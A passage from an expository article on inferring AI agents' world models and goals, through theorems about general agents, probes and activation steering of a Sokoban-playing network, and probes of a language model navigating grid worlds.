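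The theorem is less useful for predicting a maze policy. It assumes that the utility is known and that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. A mouse's movements do change them, although according to the paper the result should extend to such cases. A larger problem is that the theorem assumes the agent does well under every change, which is what the evaluator wants to establish. After testing a limited set of changes, the evaluator can infer only part of the agent's model, and that part may leave out the intended goal. A mouse that pursues the upper right corner can reach it in thousands of mazes without learning anything about cheese.

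In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for environments where actions have lasting effects. Their agent accepts goals as instructions, including goals with many steps. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the agent expects to move in the direction it chooses when the ground is icy. The evaluator can offer it two ways to succeed, which are to move in the chosen direction at most k times out of n attempts, or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent commits to the more likely one, so the value of k at which it switches shows the probability it expects.

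If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.06. An agent that can handle only immediate goals may reveal nothing about its surroundings, because it doesn't need a model of them to achieve those goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the environment. For agents that choose partly at random, the guarantee holds only if δ is below one half.

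Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers a world model from a policy and a goal. An evaluator who receives a trained maze policy has neither its goal nor its world model. The policy also can't take instructions, so the evaluator can't give it the many different goals that Richens and colleagues' method requires.

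### Looking inside the network

If an agent's behavior is consistent with two world models, the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, might show which one the policy uses. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

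Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had memory and could process each position several times before it moved, but nobody had built a world model or a planning procedure into it.

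The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board alone, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

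Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the network's planned routes. These maps became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps at the start, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. In some levels, the network appeared to replace an obvious but unworkable route with a longer one.

To test whether the maps guide the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with two such routes for a box. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each type. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then added numbers from the trained probes to its activations to mark the short route as unused and point toward the long one.

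| Change to the last layer | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from trained probes | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Numbers from untrained, random probes | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely among the random probes, but the difference is still large. This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. An evaluator could use the maps to predict a whole route before the first move, even in an unfamiliar level. Bush and colleagues found plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared partway through.

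A map of the route does not show why the network chose it. If targets had always been next to a wall in training, a planned push toward a target would fit both "put boxes on targets" and "put boxes next to walls". The evaluator would still have to place targets away from walls and see where the planned route ends. The main study also covers only one network in one game. The researchers report some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether planning is common.

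The results are weaker for the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grid worlds. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The probe was right about 70% of the time overall. In 11-by-11 grids it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting map usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

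The probe may help to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of interest in the goal. But a map with the goal in a random place would also make some wrong moves look right, so the figure should be compared with the rate for such maps. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% in the decoded one, so an evaluator would have predicted them better by assuming that the agent saw the grid correctly. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions makes almost any move easier to explain.

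Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. Before the model had written out its reasoning, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but the longer plan became harder to predict.

When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read them, the agent's behavior did not change. It changed only when they altered all the layers together at certain other positions in the text. The probes may therefore have read information at positions where the model does not use it. The importance maps of Pong agents had a similar weakness.

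### Whether behavior alone is enough

Arghal and colleagues cite the bounds of Bellot and colleagues to support their view that behavior alone is not enough. The bounds show that behavior in one set of environments can leave the choice in another completely undetermined, but they don't show that observing more behavior wouldn't help. If the evaluator can build the disputed environment, they can run the policy there and see directly what it chooses, usually with little effort.

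Internal evidence takes more work to collect. The evaluator needs access to the activations, a guess about what the network represents, and thousands of labeled examples, and will probably have to train new probes for each network. A probe can also detect only what it was trained to detect.

Internal evidence would be most valuable when the evaluator can't build the new environment, such as when it depends on people or equipment that no simulator includes. It is also least reliable there, because a probe learns the link between activations and facts from the environments in its training data, and that link may not hold in others. Using the probe to choose which tests to run is more dependable. If a decoded map often puts the goal in the wrong place in large mazes, the evaluator can run more tests in large mazes, move the goal, and check whether the policy heads for the location shown on the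 map.
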